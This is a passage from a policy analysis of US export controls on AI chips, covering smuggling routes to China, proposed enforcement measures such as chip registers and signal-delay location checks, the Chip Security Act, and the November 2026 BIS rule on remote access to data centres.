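The register would be hard to keep current, because chips change hands abroad and foreign resellers may not report those sales. Avellar and Grunewald think covering all of them may not be feasible in every country. An incomplete register would still help if BIS treated a gap as a reason to investigate. But anyone who broke into it would learn where most of the world's AI computing power is.

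### Rewards for informants

Large-scale smuggling involves many people, including those who order replica servers, peel off Nvidia's labels and book the freight to Hong Kong. Any of them could report it, but few have much reason to risk their jobs.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. It has paid more than $2 billion since the programme began. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create a similar programme at BIS. The act is not among the three chip measures that Reuters lists in this year's defence bill.

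If an illegal sale of $50 million of servers drew the maximum penalty, the reward for reporting it could be $10–30 million, while a warehouse worker in Malaysia earns a few thousand dollars a year.

Rewards cost the government little because they are paid from offenders' fines. But front companies with no assets and fugitives in Shenzhen don't pay fines, so unless BIS could also pay rewards from a general fund, the programme would work best in cases involving employees of real manufacturers and cloud companies. Rewards may also attract false tips from competitors or dismissed employees, which take investigators time to check. Informants abroad may face retaliation or prosecution for revealing trade secrets, and US law can't protect them there.

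Even so, this may be the best value of the cheap measures, because smugglers would have to worry about everyone they hire, and it does not depend on BIS guessing which of thousands of warehouses to visit.

### Stricter duties for sellers

Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and server makers are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they have "knowledge" of it. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia's business was built so that it did not have to know where its chips ended up. After the company's earlier denials, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

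In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the company had since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on export controls. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, but Nvidia knows more about its customers than BIS does and can refuse to supply them.

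BIS could require sellers to check buyers more closely before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters screen company filings in high-risk cases for hidden links to restricted buyers, and that outside auditors confirm the screening is done properly. This would catch a front company whose owner appears in a public register. It would be less useful against a real company that agrees to order chips for someone else, as Company-1 allegedly did.

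Export controls would be harder to evade if sellers' duties continued after the sale. BIS could, for example, forbid a server maker from filling a large repeat order until the customer had shown that the previous servers were running at the declared address. Smugglers would then lose their supplier after one order, or have to install every batch and show it working before they moved it. Honest customers whose buildings were behind schedule would also have to wait, so BIS would need exceptions for them.

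Raising the maximum penalty would not deter more sellers if BIS left its settlements unchanged. A seller with a 10% profit margin already has reason to refuse a doubtful order if the chance of paying the maximum is above 5%. If BIS normally settles for a quarter of the maximum, the chance of having to pay a settlement must exceed 20%. Penalties for individuals probably matter more. A company could hold back sales commissions until it had confirmed the installation, and prosecutors could charge more managers who deliberately ignored warnings.

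Companies object that they cannot police customers several steps down the supply chain. A small distributor cannot inspect a data centre in Johor, and a duty that only Dell and Supermicro could meet would push small firms out of the market. Basing the duty on the size of the order would answer most of this objection, because any company that sells $50 million of servers can pay for a site visit.

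### Enforcement by Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

The governments of the trading hubs can search a warehouse or stop a container without asking Washington to extradite anyone. They enforce their own laws, which differ:

- **Singapore** can prosecute someone who lies to a supplier, as it did in the $390 million server case. It can also act on false customs declarations.
- **Malaysia** has required a permit since July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the government. Its two server seizures in 2026 suggest that customs officers do look.
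- **Taiwan** has its own permit system for strategic high-tech goods. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025.

Taiwan is in some ways the most useful of the three, because TSMC makes the chips there and many servers are first shipped from there. A server that goes from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Malaysia passes through Taiwanese and Malaysian customs but never enters the United States. If the two customs agencies shared records, they could check that each server declared for Malaysia arrived, and ask what happened to those that left again.

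More customs work would demand little of the United States, but it would create difficulties for the hubs. Opening containers slows trade, which provides much of Singapore's income, and both Singapore and Malaysia want good relations with China. Neither has promised to enforce every US restriction. In return for their help, Washington could issue licences under the November rule faster to countries that check shipments well and more slowly to those that do not.

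Local prosecutors can also do little when nobody has lied. Singapore's fraud law does not apply to a dealer who openly sells a server to a Chinese buyer and fills in every form correctly.

### How signal delay can show where a chip is

Location verification uses technical methods to check roughly where a chip is after it is sold. The leading method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

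A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

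maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, or on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

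The method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a poor connection. Using more landmark servers narrows down the possible locations, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of every server.

Using reply times to check that a chip is outside China is harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 150 km from the border, so a server there can rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip's reply takes less than about 1.5 milliseconds. The check is much easier in Malaysia and Indonesia, which are farther away. The method can't give a street address or show who is using the chip or for what.

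The method also works only while a chip is powered on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald stress that it detects nothing during shipping and storage, when much diversion takes place. For example, a server shipped in its box from a Malaysian warehouse to China can't answer requests on the way.

A chip's failure to respond could still be informative if officials had a register. They would know that a company had bought 1,000 servers and that 400 had not come online three months after delivery. The company might have a good explanation, such as a late power connection, but an inspector would know which serial numbers to ask for. Regular location checks would have shown which of Megaspeed's missing chips had never run in Southeast Asia and when the others had stopped responding.

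### Cost and reliability

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of four smuggled B300 servers in Shenzhen in December 2026. Researchers have already built a rough version for the H100.

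The paper surveys ten ways to verify compliance that exporters, auditors or BIS could introduce within about a year. It rates delay-based verification as highly effective and not invasive, and suggests using it continuously, with video checks or visits when something looks wrong. This order is sensible because delay-based verification is cheap and covers every connected chip, and BIS can use the results to decide where to send its few inspectors.

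The paper also acknowledges that a determined and well-equipped owner could interfere with the measurements. The method can still be useful, because smugglers would need money and skill to hide each cluster, which a dealer who sells a few servers at a time may not have. It would be less of an obstacle to a large company with government help.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a stronger location check that uses a 5G radio built into the chip's package, so that the chip's reply does not depend on software the owner controls. The chip would receive short-term permission to run each time it passed the check, and would stop if the permission expired. They have only simulated the radio link. The design would require a private 5G cell at each approved site, and it could not help with the chips on sale today because it needs new hardware.

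### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters at the time whether this could prevent smuggling. A year later Huang told senators that the company had developed and deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling.

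The software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the customer installs it and can remove it. A smuggler would never turn it on, so it can mainly help honest companies discover that somebody has stolen or diverted their equipment. Nvidia could make it much more useful by requiring large buyers in high-risk countries to keep it running as a condition of sale and support. Nvidia could then at least treat buyers that refused as possible smugglers.

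The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's industry group, has been more doubtful, and in March 2026 it called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product both support his account. The remaining doubts are about how well tracking would work against someone trying to defeat it.

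### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

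On 8 December House Republicans released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote on it within days. The bill would also need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June, which Congress may have changed since. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Despite the name, this need not be anything in the chip. The department could choose among:

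- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another company the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland might only have to send in a statement, while a new company in Johor might need signal checks and audits.

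If the president signed such a law in December 2026, the department would report to Congress by July 2027, propose a rule by September and finish it by December. It could wait until late 2030 to add any stronger mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises this pace and notes that the 2025 bill gave the department 180 days for the first requirement. She writes as a layperson, but her dates are correct. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and that the department may keep a register of chips but does not have to.

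The June text is also weaker than the committee's March version in a way she does not discuss. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still outside China. The June text made this optional by changing "includes" to "may include". The original Senate bill went further than either version, requiring companies to report credible information that a chip had been moved, changed users or been tampered with. Without a duty to report, a company would not have to tell anyone if 400 servers stopped responding.

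The text itself sets two other limits. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, so it leaves out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, although prosecutors say smugglers sent both to China. It also applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred, so a server that reached Malaysia in 2026 and stays with its owner would not need a mechanism. Nvidia could extend signal checks to many of these chips with a firmware update, but the owner would have to install it.

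### Objections about security and trust

Nvidia's main public objection is that built-in controls make chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hidden way to control or disable a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such mechanisms from optional software that the owner controls.

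The security argument against a kill switch is strong. If one secret command could stop every Nvidia chip, an attacker who stole it could shut down hospitals, banks and AI laboratories around the world. The argument is much weaker against having chips send a signed reply to a timing request. The reply reveals the chip's identity and approximate distance, but gives the server no control over the chip and no access to its data. Outside experts should test the new software for mistakes, but customers already have to trust Nvidia's firmware and drivers.

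Huizenga's text reflects this distinction. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that stops a chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to hardware. But it doesn't forbid these things, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. It also orders later studies of ways to prevent "unauthorized use". Foreign customers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks are only the first step. Congress could address this concern by banning compulsory kill switches.

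The Chinese government has made a similar complaint. In 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its chips and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. A year later Beijing called the move to add the chip measures to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

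The complaint suits Beijing, which prefers domestic chips, but it is not baseless, because Washington would also object if it suspected a rival of tracking computers in American data centres. One reply is that most chips under these rules should not be in China. That reply does not cover licensed H200s, which would also need a tracking mechanism, and tracking could give Beijing another reason to keep them out.

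Buyers in friendly countries matter more for Nvidia's sales. They may dislike an American company knowing where their chips are, and Huawei would gladly offer them an alternative, though its output is too small to supply many for now. Buyers who refuse signal checks could accept audits instead, if the department allowed it. Under Huizenga's text, the department would also consider whether it could relax export controls for countries whose chips have these mechanisms. A company in Thailand might accept tracking if it could then get its servers without waiting six months for a licence.

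### Where each measure would interrupt the route

| Measure | Step it would interrupt | Example from a known or alleged case |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks by sellers | The front company's order | Janford Realtor, which never dealt in property, bought chips |
| Notice of large sales | The order, before the servers leave | Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers over about two years |
| Higher personal risk for staff | The false paperwork | Supermicro managers allegedly helped to invent an end user |
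| Surprise inspections and random returns | Storage at the hub | Company-1 allegedly prepared replicas for inspectors |
| Rewards for informants | The false paperwork and the repacking | Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels |
| Customs checks by hub countries | The last leg to China | Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport |
| Chip register | Resale, or a quiet disappearance from storage | Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips |
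| Location verification | Installation, or removal after installation | DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly dismantled servers after an inspection |

A register, signal checks and surprise inspections would work best together. The register would list the chips a company should have, signal checks would show which of them are running nearby, and inspectors would look for the rest. Rewards for informants would also help and need no new technology. None of these measures would recover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, where US inspectors need Beijing's consent to visit and owners don't have to respond to signal checks.

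None of these measures would stop a lawful rental unless the law changes. If a Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, which is still below the limit in the November rule, every chip is where its owner said it would be. An inspector would find the servers running and the serial numbers matching the register, and the chips would reply to location checks within a few milliseconds.

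## Can the legal gaps be closed, and has the November 2026 rule done it?

BIS changed the rules on rentals on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, which closes most of the rental gap outside the United States. They also need one for most AI chips sent to five countries, a requirement aimed mainly at smuggling. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and small clusters elsewhere.

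BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses the label "SI", for super intelligence, for the same AI chips as before because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

### The data-centre licence

BIS now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if the sender knows it is for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, whatever the owner's nationality. "Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the tenants are.

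"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | About 60,000 | 200 | 25 |

The B300's TPP is high because the measure uses whichever number format gives the highest score, and the B300 is exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers. Developers mostly train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and a B300 is little faster than a B200 with those. A tenant that rents 200 B300s therefore reaches the limit, while one that rents 200 B200s gets almost the same training speed and uses only 60% of the limit.

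The large rentals with published chip counts are far above the limit. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times.

A cluster just under the limit is still useful. About 750 H100s could train a model like Tencent's 2024 Hunyuan-Large in 12 weeks. DePue estimated that leading Chinese models of 2026 each needed 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. On 333 B200s, the smallest of those training runs would take three to four and a half months, and the largest at least a year and a half.

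BIS does not make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, because its summary refers to "companies" and its longer explanation to "an entity". Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s in one building would be over the limit together but far below it separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how BIS will add up computing power.

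BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator's sites in two different cities may count as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

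BIS also withheld a common exemption here. Foreign-made goods normally fall outside the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Without that exemption, a manufacturer in South Korea can't avoid the rule by building an Nvidia chip into an expensive machine.

BIS will review applications for this licence case by case. A Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so renting remains easier to get approved, at least under the written rules. Licence applications are normally confidential, so the public may not learn for some time how many BIS grants.

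### New tenants and existing tenants

A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips have arrived. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, loses those customers a year later and offers the chips to Alibaba. BIS treats this as a new use that requires a licence, and the operator may have to apply even if it was not a party to the original export.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS warns that those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat to block future chip orders is serious for any operator that plans to expand. It would matter much less to an operator that already had all the chips it needed and was happy to run them until they wore out.

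The 90 days are also about as long as one training run. A Chinese developer that already had a large cluster in November could finish training a model on it before the deadline and transfer the weights to China. BIS could not easily have avoided this entirely, since an immediate cut-off would have left operators with broken contracts and idle chips, but a 30-day limit would have interrupted most large runs. BIS chose 30 days for another transitional measure, which exempts some shipments already on their way.

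### Recommendation systems

The data-centre requirement does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large ones, could benefit most.

The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, so an operator may have only the tenant's word for how the chips are used. A tenant that lied to get the exemption would be breaking the law, and an operator that ignored obvious signs could be too. Without some way to check workloads, though, the exemption is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse. BIS could reduce the risk by requiring tenants to keep records of their jobs and let auditors inspect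 a sample.

### The five-country licence

The second requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This part targets smuggling by letting officials examine a buyer before the chips leave. If the requirement had existed when Company-1 placed its orders, Supermicro would have had to tell BIS who the servers were for, and BIS could have asked to see the data centre. The people accused of faking documents for Supermicro's compliance team might have faked them for BIS too, but they would have had to deceive officials with no financial interest in the sale.

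It also gives BIS more information about rentals. A Malaysian operator that wants new chips now has to explain its business even if it claims to have no Chinese customers.

Brazil is an odd country to list, since no publicly known smuggling case went through it. TikTok's plan for a very large data centre there may have had more to do with the choice. Smugglers can also try countries that are not on the list. Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder, allegedly arranged one large order through a company in Japan, where buyers still need no licence for ordinary purchases.

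Companies do not need the five-country licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. In return, exporters have to file monthly reports on these shipments, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence from BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

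The exclusion saves BIS from reviewing many applications from well-known companies, but a company headquartered in America can still be dishonest. Janford Realtor, the front company in the Florida smuggling case, was American. The exclusion applies only to the five-country licence. If Oracle wanted more chips for the cluster it built for ByteDance in Johor, its supplier would still need a data-centre licence, unless the cluster ran only recommendation systems.

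### Changes for chip factories

The rule also tightens the checks on advanced processors ordered from a foundry such as TSMC. The foundry must presume that they are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which exports of such chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter too.

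The five-country licence requirement matters at least as much here, because TSMC now needs a licence to deliver a restricted AI chip to a designer in Singapore. The old weakness remains for designers in countries where no licence requirement applies.

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also removed a control on model weights that had never been enforced, so a Chinese developer that trains a model abroad can normally still send the finished weights home.

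### How the rule applies to common arrangements

| Arrangement since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator for a Chinese tenant | Yes | Both requirements apply |
| A supplier ships 2,000 H100s to a Japanese operator for a Chinese tenant | Yes | The data-centre requirement applies everywhere abroad |
| A supplier ships 500 H100s to a Japanese operator for its only Chinese tenant | No | The cluster is below 12 million TPP |
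| A Japanese operator switches 2,000 installed H100s from European to Chinese tenants | Yes | The chips have a new use |
| A Japanese operator continues a 2025 lease of 2,000 H100s to a Chinese tenant | Yes, by 17 February 2027 | The 90-day provision applies |
| An American company ships 2,000 B200s to its own data centre in Malaysia for American customers | No, but the exporter must report | The company has its headquarters in the United States |
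| A data centre in Texas rents 2,000 B200s to a Chinese company | No | The chips are not exported or transferred abroad |

Even a server built in Taiwan and shipped to Texas is outside the rule, since it is an import. This matters because American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to US chips, according to the estimate Rogelberg cited. If Chinese companies rent a total of about 1 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, 13% is about 130,000.

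### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. It also covers some activities of US persons, such as help for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence. It does not mention renting out computing time. When a Malaysian operator rents computing time on its chips to a Chinese company, only data crosses a border, and no US person has to be involved.

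BIS therefore regulates the chip's use rather than its rental. It can bar anyone from sending a chip to Malaysia for a particular purpose, and serving a large Chinese customer is now one of those purposes. Export controls have worked this way for decades, restricting ordinary goods when they are meant for use in missiles or nuclear weapons. The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without overturning it.

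BIS has a strong legal basis for putting a condition on a new shipment. Its claim to authority over a later change of tenant is also reasonable, because a change in a chip's end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer. An operator could argue that it remains the end user and that the use, running a cloud business, has not changed. That argument fits the 2009 opinion quite well, but BIS can answer that it has now defined the use more narrowly.

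BIS's legal case is weakest against a lease that began before the rule and continues unchanged. The chip has not moved, and the operator, tenant and work are the same, so nothing that the Act calls a transfer seems to have happened since the rule took effect. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports, since it can refuse future licences without proving that the old lease was illegal.

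BIS would have even more trouble going further. It could not use the same method to require a licence for a rental in Texas, because selling chips to an American data centre isn't an export. The Commerce Department has emergency powers under other laws, and in January 2024 it proposed using them to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but a duty to report is much weaker than a licence requirement.

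Operators may struggle to get a court to settle any of this. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which would help an operator. But Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging a regulation. An operator would probably have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or break the rule and raise the argument when BIS tried to punish it. Few companies that depend on further deliveries from Nvidia would take that risk.

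### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may control. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS could then regulate foreign persons' use of EAR-covered items over the internet or through a cloud service. The law firm says that BIS has been trying for 15 years to explain how export controls apply to cloud computing, and that many people see a gap in its powers.

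The bill's reach would be wide because the EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States as well as American chips abroad. BIS could require a licence for a Chinese company to rent chips in Texas. It could also control an old lease without having to find a transfer. BIS would still need to write a rule and choose a threshold, because the bill itself would not ban any of this.

Cloud companies have reason to worry about how BIS would use that power, because millions of foreigners use American computers remotely every day and a badly drafted rule could require checks on people who rent a single chip for an hour. A limit like the one in the November rule would exempt nearly all of these users.

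The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

An operator accused of breaking the November rule could also cite the bill as evidence that the House thought BIS needed a new law to control remote access. BIS could reply that the House wanted to remove doubt about BIS's existing authority or to reach rentals inside the United States. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, so the operator's argument would probably not decide a case by itself.

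### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

In the document containing the rule, BIS also says that some earlier rentals broke the law. Morrison Foerster considers these claims open to challenge. The claims matter to any company that supplied, financed or ran a cluster for a Chinese tenant before November 2026.

The argument for BIS rests on the headquarters test, which since 2023 has covered chips meant for Chinese companies abroad. If an operator bought a cluster only after signing a Chinese tenant, and the tenant used every chip for its whole useful life, the chips were arguably meant for the tenant. INF Tech's deal in Jakarta comes close to this, because the Indonesian buyer ordered the racks after the seller had found INF Tech to rent them.

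There are several good arguments on the other side:

- In 2009 BIS told the industry that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and it took a similar view in 2014. It did not withdraw either opinion before the rule.
- In its May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese companies, BIS warned suppliers about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The warning would have made little sense if every large rental to a Chinese company already needed a licence.
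- BIS describes the November restrictions as "new" and as an extension of existing controls.
- Officials knew about large rentals for years, and no public case shows BIS penalising a company for one.

The arguments against BIS are stronger for most deals. They are strongest for an operator that bought chips for a general cloud business and later rented some to Chinese customers. BIS has a better case against a supplier that knew its chips would serve one Chinese company from the first day, but even that supplier could say it relied on the 2009 opinion. Prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that it wilfully broke the law.

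BIS can impose most civil penalties without proving intent, and it generally has five years to bring a case. If the original shipment was illegal, General Prohibition Ten could also apply to companies that now knowingly service or finance the chips. A bank that lends to a Malaysian data centre might therefore ask about the centre's tenants in 2024 as well as in 2027.

BIS dealt with a similar problem in May 2026, over past sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) noted that BIS pointed companies at the time to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, which may signal more enforcement. Operators with old Chinese leases face a difficult choice about whether to disclose them, because disclosing a deal that was probably legal would invite an investigation.

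### Three hard cases

A Chinese developer could rent 300 B200s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator would be below the limit, but the developer would have 1,200 chips. BIS would count them together only if the data centres were linked. The definition seems to have been written for sites that one operator runs as a single system, but it also covers digital links. A developer that connected all four sites for one training run might therefore create such a link itself. The operators would need a licence only if they knew, or were aware of a high probability, that the sites would be used this way, and they may never find out.

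The technical obstacle may be more important than the legal one. Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have developed ways to exchange data less often, but these methods add complexity and can waste computing power. A developer that only wants to run a finished model doesn't have this problem, because each site can answer its own users. The rule is therefore much better at stopping large training runs than at limiting the use of finished models.

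In the second case, a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 5,000 B200s in Japan and lets Alibaba use them. The rule covers direct and indirect access, so adding a reseller makes no legal difference. Nor does the Singapore shell company through which Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed, because Alibaba was its ultimate parent. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and a new company that wants thousands of chips should make them suspicious.

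The reseller is harder to detect if it has a real business and many customers. A Japanese operator can check who owns the reseller but may not be able to see who logs in, so it would be wise to require the reseller to identify its customers. If the reseller lies convincingly, the reseller, not the operator, will probably have broken the law, and Alibaba will still have its computing power. The new rule thus turns some formerly lawful rental into something much like smuggling, with a front company that hides the real user.

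It is also unclear what the rule covers when the intermediary sells a finished service. An American company that downloads Moonshot's published model Kimi K3 and runs it in Japan for its own customers is not providing computing power to a Chinese company. It probably is if Moonshot pays it to run the model for Moonshot's customers, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

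The third case is a Chinese founder who moves a start-up's headquarters to Singapore, as the developers of the AI agent Manus did in 2025. The test is where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not the founder's citizenship. If the managers, staff and parent company have all moved, the start-up can rent as many chips in Japan as any other Singapore company. If it has only registered a new company while the managers still work in Beijing, BIS could treat it as Chinese.

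Many cases would fall between these two. A start-up might have its chief executive in Singapore, its engineers in Hangzhou and its main investor in Shanghai. BIS wants suppliers to look into Chinese ownership and control, but a Chinese investor does not automatically make a company Chinese under the headquarters test. The suspended 50% rule would not close this gap, because it covers only companies owned by firms on the Entity List. Moving abroad is realistic for a start-up with 50 employees but not for Tencent or Alibaba, which limits how much computing power could escape the rule this way.

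### Reactions to the rule

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. He said that China had exploited dangerous loopholes for years, although most of the rentals were probably lawful.

The rule also drew criticism because, as BIS acknowledged, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

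Companies now have to ask BIS what "linked" means in the rule and how to add up several tenants, and BIS has to interpret wording that other departments chose. But BIS had shelved its own earlier drafts, so the rule might not exist if the White House had left the work to BIS.

The timing was also political. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Morrison Foerster connected the rule to worldwide attention on diversion and the prospect of tough questions from Congress. These pressures may explain why some definitions still need work, though they don't make it a bad rule.

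Morrison Foerster said that parts of the rule had surprised the industry and would affect many kinds of company. Much of the burden falls on data-centre operators, which have to investigate customers they may have served for years and replace those they lose. The effect on Nvidia is less clear, because it may lose orders that foreign operators would have placed for Chinese tenants but can sell the same chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply.

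The hub countries have reasons to cooperate. BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put companies in those countries on the Entity List. Malaysia has already advised its data centres to drop several blacklisted firms. But Singapore and Thailand could reasonably complain that the exclusion for American companies puts their own cloud companies at a disadvantage at home.

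Beijing objects to American chip controls in general and has condemned the measures now before Congress. It may mind the rental rule less than its public statements suggest, because the rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Huawei's chips. Moonshot and other developers that depend on foreign data centres have much more to lose.

### Chip measures in the defence bill

By October 2026 Congress had two versions of the annual defence bill, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the text released on 8 December includes three export control measures. It cites a Bloomberg report that the measures had bipartisan support and were likely to pass within days.

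The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips, which bears on smuggling. The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines, so it would affect how many chips China can produce itself. The AI Overwatch Act deals with licensed sales. It would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

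BIS already reviews Blackwell sales to China under a presumption of denial, so the AI Overwatch Act would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from approving such sales in a trade deal, as he did with the H200. H200 sales could continue case by case.

Some conservatives wanted Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued against including provisions that could harm the American AI chip industry. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a law on water projects and another on forests. Sponsors attach unrelated measures such as the chip provisions to the defence bill because a separate bill could wait in the Senate until it expired.

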